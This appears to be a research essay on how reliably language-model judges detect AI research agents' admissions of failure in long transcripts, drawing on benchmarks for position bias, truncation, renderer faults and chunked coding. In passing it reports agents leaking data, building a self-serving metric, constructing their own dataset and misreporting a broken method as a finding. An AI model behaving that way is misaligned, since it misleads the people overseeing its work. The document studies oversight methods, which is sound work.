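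Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on, so that the models wrote out a long chain of thought before answering. Accuracy then varied even less with position, and they describe such models as almost immune to position bias. To find out why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of these, and in another 28% it had cited supporting passages but left out the most relevant one. This is encouraging for transcript coding, where a judge often has to compare an agent's complaint about a fault with a later message that the fault is fixed.

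The comparison with 2023 makes the newer models look somewhat better than it should, because Li and colleagues filled their inputs with random passages, which the earlier experiment had shown to be easier than similar ones. They also do not report how long the inputs were. If the passages were about as long as in 2023, 20 of them would total roughly 3,000 tokens, and even passages five times as long would total only 15,000.

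Transcripts can be far longer than 20 passages. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, the longest logs in AutoResearchEval exceed a million tokens. Even a transcript of 100,000 tokens is as long as nearly 700 passages of the size used in 2023. A two-point gap among 20 passages is weak evidence of how a judge will handle that much text.

An older benchmark, *HELMET* (2024), did test the position effect in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, placing the target at six evenly spaced depths. The models generally did best when the target was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with a target in the middle than with one at the very start, so performance does not always follow a U-shaped curve.

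Those models are now two years old. If current judges also favor the most recent material in their input, they would most easily find elicited self-reviews, which usually come near the end of a run. They would be more likely to miss the unprompted admissions that an agent makes during its experiments. Their count of admissions might be only a little too low, but agents would seem much less willing to volunteer bad news than they were.

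### What length does on its own

A passage can also become harder to find just because there is more text around it, whatever its position. In the 2023 experiment, the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 61% of the time when the answer was in the fifth of 10 passages, but 51% of the time when it was in the fifteenth of 30.

Some recent models still do worse on much longer inputs. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analysis across a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 on inputs of 128,000 tokens and 50.73 on inputs of a million, and the other models tested at a million tokens did far worse. Length may not explain the whole drop, because a larger collection may also contain more evidence to combine.

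MRCR is a purer test of retrieval, and AI companies often cite it when they release a model. As LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains, the model receives a long synthetic conversation in which the same request occurs several times, and has to retrieve one particular instance. The eight-needle version has eight such instances (a "needle" is the target text hidden in a long input). The scores below are second-hand. The technology site allthings.how gives the Opus figures from Anthropic's documentation, Simon Willison reports those for GPT-6 Astra on his weblog, and *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) has the other two.

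| Model | Shorter inputs | Inputs of up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000 tokens) | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000 tokens) | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 24.5% |

Companies may test under different conditions, and *Long Context Benchmarks* gives a slightly lower figure, 76%, for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens. But these details can't explain such large differences between models. GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that length no longer has to be an obstacle to this kind of retrieval.

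The newest model is not necessarily the best judge. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on coding tests but almost 33 points lower on MRCR at 256,000 tokens. A researcher who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 halfway through a project might therefore find fewer admissions in the later runs, even if the agents behaved the same way.

### When the question and the passage share few words

Retrieval tests often let a model find its target by matching words. The NoLiMa ("no literal matching") benchmark removes most of this help. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The sentence never mentions Dresden, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city.

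This is very difficult for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two of them on NoLiMa and a more ordinary question-answering task. When the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on the ordinary task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 85.2% to 75.4% on the ordinary task and from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa.

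Even with short inputs, scores were about 50 points lower on NoLiMa than on the ordinary task, whereas making the ordinary task's inputs eight times longer lowered scores by only about 10 points. Longer inputs also reduced scores by a much larger proportion when there were few words to match. But the questions differ in other ways too. A small model may not know that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden, and would then fail however carefully it searched. A frontier model is likely to know this, so the NoLiMa scores above are a poor guide to its absolute accuracy.

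Some evidence suggests that other models have the same problem. *SCOUT* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy dropped sharply on inputs longer than 100,000 tokens when the key information was implicit. It also argues that near-perfect scores on simple retrieval tests give the false impression that long inputs are a solved problem.

Failure acknowledgments are closer to the opera-house sentence than to the targets in MRCR. Suppose a judge is asked whether the agent admitted that its method failed. The wheat agent's remark that the image model "predicts the same yield everywhere" is part of such an admission but contains neither "method" nor "failed". One AutoResearchEval agent wrote that its metric "trivially rewards AI-only" processing, and another disclosed that its dataset and the effects in it "are all my construction". To recognise these statements as admissions, the judge needs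 to understand what they imply for the result.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a hidden sentence is easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to the text around it. A remark about a broken experiment, surrounded by error messages, failed tests and debugging notes, is harder to find than a remark about an opera house in an unrelated book.

*UNREAL* (2026) uses NoLiMa to compare more directly the effects of random distracting passages and ones that a retrieval system selected for the question. The passage with the answer was always present. The selected passages lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages. A long transcript of a troubled run has plenty of passages like the selected ones.

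### Finding one instance or finding them all

A judge counting mentions has to find all of them without knowing how many there are. MRCR doesn't test this, because the model only has to return one of the eight needles. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% therefore doesn't mean that it would find 96.3% of the admissions in a transcript.

The importance of this depends on the unit of counting. If a judge has probability *p* of noticing each mention, and the mentions are independent, then the chance of finding an event with *m* mentions is

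1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

The wheat agent mentioned its leaked data three times and its failed training twice. A judge that notices 60% of mentions will find three of the five on average. It has a 94% chance of finding the leak at least once, an 84% chance of finding the failed training at least once, and a 99% chance of marking the run as positive. The judge therefore undercounts mentions badly, events slightly, and positive runs hardly at all.

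Misses are unlikely to be independent. Agents often repeat an admission in similar words, and a judge that fails to recognise the wording once may well fail again. Repetition then helps much less than the formula implies, and it doesn't help at all when the agent makes an admission only once.

### A judging test with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens

In most of the tests so far, a model answers a question, whereas a coder has to make a judgment. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested judges on LongRewardBench, where each item has a long context and the judge has to choose the better of two candidate responses, so guessing would be right half the time.

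Kev-4B, the weakest judge in the table below, is a decision model. Such models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text, so they take little compute to run. The figures cover the 216 pairs that fit within Kev-4B's input limit.

| Judge | 4K tokens (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
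| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |

Subramanian says GPT-5.6's accuracy stayed at about 81% across the lengths, and its overall accuracy was 81% without reasoning and 82% with it. Kev-4B was about as accurate as the other judges at 4,000 tokens, but its accuracy was nearly 20 points lower at 8,000. Haiku and Opus also scored lower on longer inputs, though their decline was less steady.

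The samples are too small to show small differences reliably. With 59 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so GPT-5.6's dip at 16,000 tokens may be due to chance. In the last column, a single pair changes the accuracy by 11 points.

Some judges could not process the longest inputs. One decision model, d1-ultra, gave no verdict on 92 of the 243 pairs in the full set, mostly because the text exceeded its limit. Subramanian counted these as errors. In transcript coding, the same problem could easily go unnoticed if the software recorded a rejected transcript as containing no acknowledgment.

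Choosing between two responses is also easier in some ways than detecting an admission. A judge can tell from the responses which parts of the context matter, and may prefer the right one because it is more plausible, without finding the relevant passage. One of the two is always correct, so the test cannot measure how often a judge reports something that isn't there. GPT-5.6's steady accuracy shows that a strong model can still make useful judgments with 64,000 tokens of context, but estimating recall for admissions requires tests on agent transcripts.

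### The likeliest problem for current judges

Of the four difficulties, the lack of shared wording is the most likely reason for a strong judge to miss an acknowledgment, especially in a long transcript full of similar-looking errors. The position effect has fallen to two or three points in short English inputs, and GPT-6 Astra's MRCR results show that a model can succeed with a million tokens when the prompt specifies what to find. No equally strong result exists for frontier models searching long inputs for implicit statements. The evidence that wording is the main difficulty is still partly indirect, because the clearest NoLiMa figures come from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

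Length matters more for cheaper judges, which a researcher with hundreds of transcripts may be tempted to use. Kev-4B's accuracy fell sharply at only 8,000 tokens, so length alone could make such a judge unreliable. Missing some mentions is a serious problem mainly for studies that count them.

If wording is the main problem, judges will miss some admissions more often than others. In the load forecast, the agent called its baseline "almost certainly broken" in a section headed "Peer Review", which a judge has a good chance of recognising as an admission. An unprompted remark that a metric "trivially rewards" one side is much easier to miss. A researcher who tests a judge only on explicit admissions will overestimate its recall.

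## What does a judge miss when it reads the whole transcript at once?

A judge cannot find an admission that is missing from its input. In most tests of position, length and wording, the researchers made sure that the target passage was in the input. In transcript coding, the software that converts the log into text for the judge may shorten it or leave parts out. A researcher can then believe that the judge has read the whole transcript when it has read only some of it.

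### Cutting long transcripts short

Software often cuts a transcript to fit a length limit. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how this affected a judge of customer-service agents. The agents worked on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent looks up and changes flight bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had to decide whether the agent had handled each request correctly. It received at most 600 characters of any tool output, and only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, and 57 of those exceeded the transcript limit.

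Im then gave the judge all 120 conversations in full. Its agreement with the human labels rose by at most two percentage points, which could easily be chance. In 11 of the conversations, the agent had made a change that the company's policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking that wasn't eligible for cancellation. The judge had approved all 11 from the shortened transcripts, and it still approved 10 from the full ones. A version of the judge that also had the policy document approved all 11 with either type of transcript.

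The judge mainly struggled here to recognise an improper change, so the missing text made little difference. Truncation probably harms a count of admissions more, because no judge can find an admission that the agent makes only once, in a passage the software removes. These conversations were also short compared with research runs. A 12,000-character limit would remove 99.7% of a four-million-character log.

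Keeping only the beginning and the end also preserves elicited self-reviews while removing many unprompted admissions, much as a bias towards recent text would.

Truncation can cause overcounting too. In some of Im's conversations, another model had to check each change before the agent could make it. This checker saw only the first 800 characters of each of the most recent messages. In one case, the status of an order was at character 950 of a tool output, and the checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because the status "is not confirmed by the conversation". A judge could make the same mistake when deciding whether an agent fixed a fault. If truncation removes the output showing a successful re-run, an ordinary debugging remark looks like an admission of a failure that the agent never fixed.

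Im later found a similar defect in the software that prepared transcripts for the human annotators, and fixed it before they began. Transcripts prepared for human annotators therefore also need to be checked for completeness.

### Fields that disappear on the way to the judge

A renderer, the program that turns a log into readable text, has to copy both the agent's commentary and its tool calls. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a renderer that copied only the commentary and the tool outputs. They had selected 60 steps from 30 runs for judges to assess, but 53 were blank because agents often call a tool without writing any commentary.

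The software did not catch this. It compared each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the one it had recorded earlier, and the two matched. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the software recorded the first hash, but this file was incomplete from the start.

Each of five judges assessed every step twice, and could answer that it was wrong, not wrong, or that they could not decide. The table below covers the blank steps in transcripts that ended at the step being assessed. It counts a flag only if the judge called the step wrong both times.

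| Judge | Flags on 26 blank steps that were wrong | Flags on 27 blank steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |

Opus abstained at least once on every blank step. The other four judges flagged many of the blank steps, and Luna flagged a larger share of the correct steps than of the wrong ones. Missing tool calls could therefore make one judge undercount wrong steps and another overcount them. When Xia and colleagues restored the tool calls, Opus flagged 20 of the 30 wrong steps, up from 2.

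Missing fields can also distort a comparison between coding designs. The pipeline's original purpose was to find out whether judges change their minds when they see the rest of the run. Xia and colleagues calculated

(flags on wrong steps with the full run − flags with the run cut at the step) − (the same difference for correct steps).

Most of the apparent benefit of showing Opus the full run came from a faulty renderer, which had left tool calls out of the original files. The estimated benefit was (17 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 13 with those files, and (22 − 20) − (2 − 2) = 2 with the tool calls restored. Later messages had presumably helped Opus work out what happened in the blank steps. The same problem could affect any comparison of whole-transcript coding with coding in chunks.

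A lost tool call may contain the admission itself. Agents usually create files through tool calls, so this renderer may have dropped the text of a report, a code comment or a self-review. A judge reading the load-forecast transcript without tool calls would probably miss the admission in `report.md`, unless the agent repeated it in its commentary or printed the file afterwards.

A simple test is to put a known sentence in every field of a sample log and check that each one appears in the judge's input. The pipeline should also stop when any step fails. Xia and colleagues deliberately introduced 19 faults into their pipeline, and in 14 cases a stand-in for the judge read altered or outdated text. Stopping after an error or a failed required check kept 11 of the 19 faulty runs from reaching the stand-in.

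### Text that the log may not contain

Even a perfect renderer cannot restore text that nobody saved, and compaction can cause this kind of loss. Suppose the wheat agent writes that its image model never converged, and the software later replaces that part of its context with the summary "tried an image model, then moved on to weather data". If the log keeps only this summary, the admission is lost. A judge may instead count an admission twice if the log keeps both the original messages and a summary that repeats it.

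No one seems to have measured how many admissions remain after compaction. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) mentions a loosely related result for BenchGuard, a tool that looks for errors in benchmarks. On one benchmark, giving the tool full transcripts raised one model's recall from 83.3% to 91.7%. On another, where only summaries were available, the benefit of adding them was inconsistent. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that summaries leave out useful information.

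Sub-agents cause a different problem, because each may have its own log. The main agent's log might contain only the final reply of a sub-agent that spent 200 messages struggling with unusable data. Transect's separate lanes let a researcher read what each sub-agent wrote. The saved prompts can show whether the main agent had asked a sub-agent to list its problems, so an admission that looks unprompted in the sub-agent's log may turn out to have been requested.

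Some model providers withhold the reasoning or return only a summary of it. The wheat agent wrote in its reasoning that it could not defend the leaked score. Without that passage, the number of mentions drops from five to four, but the number of events stays at two because the agent also admitted the leak elsewhere. If an agent voiced its doubts only in its reasoning, losing the reasoning would change the run from positive to negative. A model with visible reasoning will also tend to look more candid than one whose reasoning is hidden, which biases comparisons between them.

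Cuts to a transcript that seem harmless separately can together remove all the evidence. If the software keeps only the beginning and end of the wheat agent's transcript, the judge loses the three mentions in messages 88 to 140 but can still learn of both events from the two in the final report. If the software drops only the tool calls, the judge loses the report but can still learn of both events from the three earlier mentions. If it does both, the judge sees none of the five mentions.

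### How much a judge finds in the text it receives

Fei and colleagues provide the most relevant figures on research runs. They tested two judges, both built on Claude Opus 5, on 50 expert-labelled runs. Each run was checked for 45 failure patterns, which made 2,250 decisions per judge. One judge received the transcript in a single call. The other, an agentic judge, could use tools to search the log and run code.

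| | Single-call judge | Agentic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Precision | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Judge's count ÷ experts' count | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| False-flag rate | about 9% | about 4% |

The last two rows follow from the published recall, precision and accuracy, if those figures pool all 2,250 decisions. The single-call judge missed more than a third of the failures that the experts found, but its total was only about 10% lower than theirs because false flags offset most of the misses.

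The agentic judge was clearly better, but its search tools may not be the reason. It also received the code and data that the agent had produced and, where they existed, the benchmark's scoring program and reference answers. It worked from a detailed rubric, and an automatic checker sent back analyses that were too thin. Fei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra files. That is plausible for a failure such as a report that contradicts the agent's code, but all these things changed at once, so their effects can't be separated. The files should matter less for admissions, which the agent wrote down, usually in the log or the report.

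The validation may also be a poor guide to how the judge behaved on the other runs. The published figures imply that the experts found about 11 patterns per run in the sample and the agentic judge about 10, but the judge found almost 16 per run across all 800 runs. A difference this large is surprising because the sample covered all eight combinations of model and agent software. The judge may have flagged failures more readily in the full collection than in the validation, which could have turned its slight undercount into an overcount.

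These figures concern failures, many of which the agents never admitted. A judge could do better on admissions because it can quote a sentence instead of reconstructing an error. It could also do worse if the admission is a passing remark in a long log. The 63.5% recall is a good reason to be cautious about single-call judging, but researchers should not use it to correct a count of admissions.

### Problems that a judge notices but does not count

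A judge can detect a problem and still leave it out of the total, as happened in Zhang, Wang and Lei's *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The judge gave every conversation a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could also add notes about suspected bugs. Human reviewers read the conversations in full and recorded recurring problems.

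In one batch, the automated system caught two of the nine patterns of problems that the reviewers confirmed. With only nine patterns, the system's true recall could be anywhere from about 6% to 55%. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the system flagged none of the conversations.

In the second result, a separate check decided which conversations to flag without using the judge's scores, so the result does not show that the judge missed the problems. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the check passed all 125. Of those notes, 114 described trouble with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

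In one of these conversations, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A careful agent would have checked the cart for dairy first. The system classified this as a brand voice problem, so a count of safety problems based on its classifications would have missed it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the coarse form and the disconnected check caused most of the misses. The notes support this, but nobody compared the notes with human labels, so we don't know how many were correct or how many defects the judge overlooked. The results do show that "none of 100 flagged" doesn't measure how well the judge read.

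Counts of admissions can go wrong in the same way. A judge scoring the load forecast for rigour and clarity may give it a low score for rigour and remark in its comments that the agent concedes its baseline is broken. A program that counts admissions from the scores will find none. AutoResearchEval has a milder version of this problem, because its 45 categories are all failures. If an agent catches a bug and honestly withdraws its claim, the judge should describe this in a section called "Credit Due", which does not feed into the failure counts. A form for counting admissions needs a separate field for them, with room for the quotation and its location.

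But a specific question does not guarantee a reliable answer. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners, which are judges that each search a transcript for one of four benchmark flaws: broken tools, access to the right answers, tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. They wrote a separate grading guide for each, and tested the finished scanners using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

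The scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person checking transcripts at random would have been unlikely to find. They also missed flaws, and their performance varied substantially with the flaw, the benchmark and the model. They may have missed more flaws than were counted, because the people who graded the 742 test transcripts could see what the scanners had reported and could easily have missed the same flaws.

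Finding no flags is therefore weak evidence unless the sample is large. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a scanner with 50% recall must flag nothing in about 120 transcripts before one can rule out a flaw that affects more than 5% of transcripts. If exactly 5% had the flaw, each transcript would have a 2.5% chance of being correctly flagged, and the chance of no correct flags in 120 would be 0.975^120, or about 5%. The same calculation applies to a judge that finds no acknowledgments in a batch of runs.

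### How an agentic judge searches a log

An agentic judge reads the log in parts rather than all at once. In AutoResearchEval, the judge starts each run in a fresh session so it cannot carry over conclusions from other runs. A purpose-built tool gives it a timeline of the agent's actions and a list of the files the agent created. The judge then uses ordinary search commands to find words in the log and reads the surrounding lines. It can also rebuild earlier versions of a file to see how the agent's work developed. It has up to 90 turns and, in most cases, 90 minutes to finish.

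This procedure suits a question that a single sentence cannot settle. If the wheat agent says at message 140 that its model never converged, the judge can look for later training runs and check which version the agent used in its report. Fei and colleagues tell their judge not to criticise a final result because of code the agent had discarded. In a search for acknowledgments, the same rule would exclude many remarks about faults the agent later fixed.

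An agentic judge that searches the log avoids some of the difficulty of reading a huge input, but it depends more on the research agent's wording. A keyword search can miss an indirectly worded remark, and the judge will then see it only if it reads that part of the log for another reason. A judge that receives the full text in one call at least has the remark in its input.

Fei and colleagues also report that an open request to criticise a run produces a critique that "collapses onto whatever is most salient in the last few thousand tokens". They give no figures for this, but it fits the tendency of some models to favour recent material. To prevent it, they required a separate section for each stage of the research, and each section had to list a minimum number of faults, normally at least ten for execution. If an analysis failed the automatic check, the next attempt had to list at least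 five more faults than the last.

Separate sections would help the judge find acknowledgments, since they make it look at the middle of the run. Quotas would only encourage it to count hedges and debugging remarks as acknowledgments, so "none" must be an acceptable answer.

### When search tools help

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) compared agentic judges with direct judges, which receive a fixed record of the run in one call. Its benchmark uses recordings of people working on computers, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within each pair produced recordings of competent work that did not match the request. In one 115-step recording, the person was supposed to put a triangle in a logo but drew a pentagon. The other steps went smoothly, so a judge has to find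 that one discrepancy.

The table shows results for five models on the 528 hardest cases. A mismatch that the judge catches counts towards its recall, and a valid recording that it rejects counts as a false flag. Missing or unreadable verdicts count as errors in both measures.

| Judge | Recall, direct | Recall, with tools | False flags, direct | False flags, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.7% | 90.0% | 43.6% | 28.2% |
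| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 89.7% | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.2% | 71.1% | 14.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 61.5% | 65.4% | 6.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% | 31.9% | 37.0% | 38.3% |

Lù and colleagues rank the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on valid and on mismatched recordings. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. Accuracy on each type of recording helps explain the difference. Of the eight models tested with and without tools, six caught more mismatches with tools, but six also rejected more valid recordings. Only GPT-5.5 improved on both types. Much of the other models' apparent improvement in searching may have come from flagging recordings more readily.

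This can turn an undercount into an overcount. Suppose 30 of 100 runs contain an acknowledgment, and Qwen's rates carry over. As a direct judge, Qwen would flag about 23 runs. With tools, it would flag about 37 but find only one more of the 30 real acknowledgments. A researcher who saw the much higher count might conclude that the tools had uncovered hidden acknowledgments.

The rates probably won't carry over, because these judges saw screenshots of people's work instead of agents' text logs. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the models used different agent software and some of the direct judges received several screenshots merged into one image. Models newer than GPT-5.5 are now available. The practical lesson is to test a judge with and without tools on runs with known labels, and to compare false flags as well as recall.

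### Visible failures that nobody admitted

A judge that understands research well may find a real failure in the log and record an admission that the agent never made. One agent in AutoResearchEval rebuilt a published method for estimating the body's internal time from gene activity and tested it on artificial data. Its version gave the same answer for nearly every input and was right 16.7% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance. The agent wrote that the method "collapses entirely", and Fei and colleagues counted 53 occurrences of "collapse" in the log.

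In those passages, the agent presented the collapse as a discovery about the published method, and it never considered that its own version might be broken. A judge who can see that the program was broken may assume the agent understood this too, and count dozens of admissions when the correct count for this failure is zero.

Some software messages are just as misleading. Another run ended with "API Error: an image in the conversation could not be processed and was removed" where the agent's closing message would normally be. The software produced this line after the agent repeatedly tried to load an oversized document. A judge that identifies a message's author by its position could easily attribute the line to the agent.

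Stricter standards can make this kind of error more common. Im also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, on the customer-service conversations. When it wasn't given the company's policy, it approved 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and failed 11 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. A judge given a long list of requirements for sound research might become similarly severe. It would notice more failures, but could also report admissions the agents did not make.

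Asking the judge for an exact quotation helps guard against some of these errors, because a program can check that the quoted words appear in a field written by the agent. A person still has to decide whether those words admit a failure, since a phrase like "collapses entirely" would pass the automatic check even if it admitted nothing.

### Why the count usually comes out low

Recall for the whole process depends on three shares:

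recall = share of admissions in the input × share of those that the judge notices × share of those that it records.

If 80% of the admissions reach the judge, and it notices 85% of those and records 90% of the ones it notices, overall recall is 61%. With a precision of 75%, the number of admissions it records would be about 18% below the true number.

No study has measured the shares of all three causes on the same research runs, so ranking them is a matter of judgment. Missing input is worth checking first, because it limits how well even a better judge can do, and a single faulty renderer can affect every run in a study. Im's judge improved only slightly when given full transcripts, which suggests that missing input doesn't always matter, but that judge was looking for improper actions and often failed to recognise them even in a complete transcript.

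An unsuitable rubric is probably the next most important cause of misses. In the coffee-ordering study, the rubric hid problems that the judge had already described in its notes. Lapses of attention seem less important for a strong judge, since the position effect has become so small in short inputs. They could still matter a good deal in very long logs, especially when an admission is brief and indirectly worded.

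Whether a judge undercounts also depends on how common acknowledgments are. If the single-call judge in AutoResearchEval had the same recall and false-flag rate for acknowledgments as for failure patterns, it would undercount them when more than about 19% of runs contained one and overcount them when fewer did. Whole-transcript counts are therefore most likely to be too low when the instructions require a self-review and most agents admit something. A count of only unprompted acknowledgments could be too high, even if the judge misses many of the real ones.

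## Does coding in chunks find more acknowledgments, and does it overcount them?

Coding a transcript in chunks usually finds more acknowledgments than coding it in a single reading, because the judge has less text to search each time. But the judge also has many more chances to flag something wrongly, and it codes each chunk without seeing what happened before or after. In a long log, the count will probably be too high unless someone checks the flags in context.

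### How a chunked scan works

Inspect Scout is an open-source library for searching agent transcripts with a language model judge. Its documentation page *Scanner Tools*, by Meridian Labs, describes how it handles long transcripts. Scout numbers the messages, starting with [M1]. If the transcript is too long for the judge, Scout cuts it into segments that each take up at most 80% of the judge's input limit. It then runs the judge on each segment separately with the same question and combines the answers.

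For acknowledgments, the question could be "Does the agent admit that its own method or result failed?" The default prompt, which Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* reproduces, requires an explanation that cites the relevant messages, such as [M88]. The numbering continues across segments, so a researcher can look up any message the judge cites. The judge can also list each admission separately, which helps in counting mentions.

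By default, Scout's segments can be up to 800,000 tokens long for a judge that accepts a million tokens, so nearly every transcript will fit into one. The researcher may believe that Scout is coding in chunks when the judge is reading the whole transcript at once. To get smaller chunks, the researcher has to override the input limit with a much lower number.

A token limit is the simplest way to decide where to cut a transcript, but it can separate a complaint from the fix that follows. Cutting at every message gives the exact location of each admission but almost no context. Cutting by phase, such as the execution and analysis stages in AutoResearchEval, keeps more related material together, but phases differ greatly in length and someone has to mark where each begins. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes a compromise for interviews with survivors of firearm violence.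 The researchers limited chunks to 256 tokens but kept each of the interviewer's turns with the reply, unless the pair was too long. For an agent, the equivalent would be keeping a tool call, its output and the agent's next message in the same chunk.

The rule for combining the answers matters as much as the cuts. Suppose the wheat agent's run has 160 messages, the agent writes its report in message 155, and the chunks are 20 messages long. One chunk contains two statements about the leaked data, another contains the remark about the failed training, and the last contains the report, which admits both. Even a judge that makes no mistakes will then produce quite different results:

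| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive if any chunk has a flag | Positive run |
| Positive if most chunks have a flag | Negative run (3 of 8 chunks) |
| Add up the flagged chunks | 3 |
| Add up the statements in all chunks | 5 |
| Merge statements about the same failure | 2 |

The "3" in the middle is neither the number of mentions nor the number of events, so adding up yes-or-no answers is a poor way to count either. Scout has ready-made versions of the first two rules, but a researcher who wants a total has to write the rule for adding up numbers.

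### Coding the same documents both ways

Dubois and colleagues advise splitting long transcripts into single messages or groups of messages, because judges often struggle with long material, for example when counting. They offer this as a consideration rather than a universal rule, and they list the effect of transcript length on accuracy among the open questions in log analysis.

In an urban planning study, *Text Chunking for Document Classification for Urban Systems Management*, Rodriguez, Sanan and colleagues (2025) directly compared coding whole papers with coding them in chunks. They had three OpenAI models code ten papers about digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a physical system such as a water network. The models decided whether each paper discussed each of 17 characteristics, reading it either whole or in chunks of 500 words. When a model read in chunks, one positive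 chunk was enough to count the characteristic as discussed. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the answers with the consensus of three human coders. The last column follows from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Input | Recall | Precision | Model's count ÷ human count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole paper | 76.6% | 91.7% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | Chunks | 95.1% | 90.6% | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole paper | 82.6% | 90.2% | 0.92 |
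| GPT-4o mini | Chunks | 86.5% | 93.6% | 0.92 |
| o1-mini | Whole paper | 72.2% | 93.9% | 0.77 |
| o1-mini | Chunks | 94.9% | 89.9% | 1.06 |

For GPT-4o and o1-mini, chunking turned a clear undercount into a slight overcount. It also made their answers more consistent across 15 repeats of the task. GPT-4o mini's recall improved by only four points, which could be chance.

Precision hardly changed, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that chunking did not make the models flag too much. Stable precision is limited evidence for that, because high precision is easy to achieve when almost every case is positive. The published figures imply that the papers discussed a given characteristic about 85% of the time. When they did not, GPT-4o's false-flag rate seems to have risen from roughly 40% to roughly 50% with chunking. If those rates carried over to 100 runs of which 30 contain an acknowledgment,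 the model would flag about 51 runs by reading whole transcripts and about 64 by reading chunks.

These results probably won't carry over exactly to agent transcripts. A paper about digital twins may discuss their uses throughout, while an agent may admit a failure only once. The prompt may also have favoured chunking. It asked whether the text mentioned the characteristic and, if not, why the paper "does not focus on it", so a model that saw the whole paper might have answered no because the characteristic was a side issue. The models are also old, and a judge that handles long inputs better would gain less from chunking.

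*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) provides similar evidence from a comparison of ways to find the decisive mistake in the log of a group of agents. A judge that read the whole log at once was best at identifying the agent responsible, while one that went through the log step by step was best at identifying the step. This suggests that chunks are more useful for locating individual statements than for judging a whole run.

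*StepFinder* (2026) explains that the step-by-step judge stops as soon as it identifies a mistake. A similar rule would work for counting runs with at least one acknowledgment, but it would find at most one event per run. An early false alarm would also end the search before the judge reached the real admission.

Judges that read whole logs can be bad at finding the right place. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 identified the step where an agent went wrong in only 2–4% of cases when given the whole log. AgentScope, which first turns the log into a structured graph of its steps, got 28–31% right. Building the graph involves much more than cutting the log into pieces, so chunking alone would probably achieve less. A small informal experiment on deceptive behaviour in agent transcripts found that reading in chunks caught many cases that a single reading had missed.

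Coding in chunks therefore probably finds more of the acknowledgments, at least with weaker judges, but there is little evidence on how often it flags acknowledgments in runs that contain none.

### How small error rates add up

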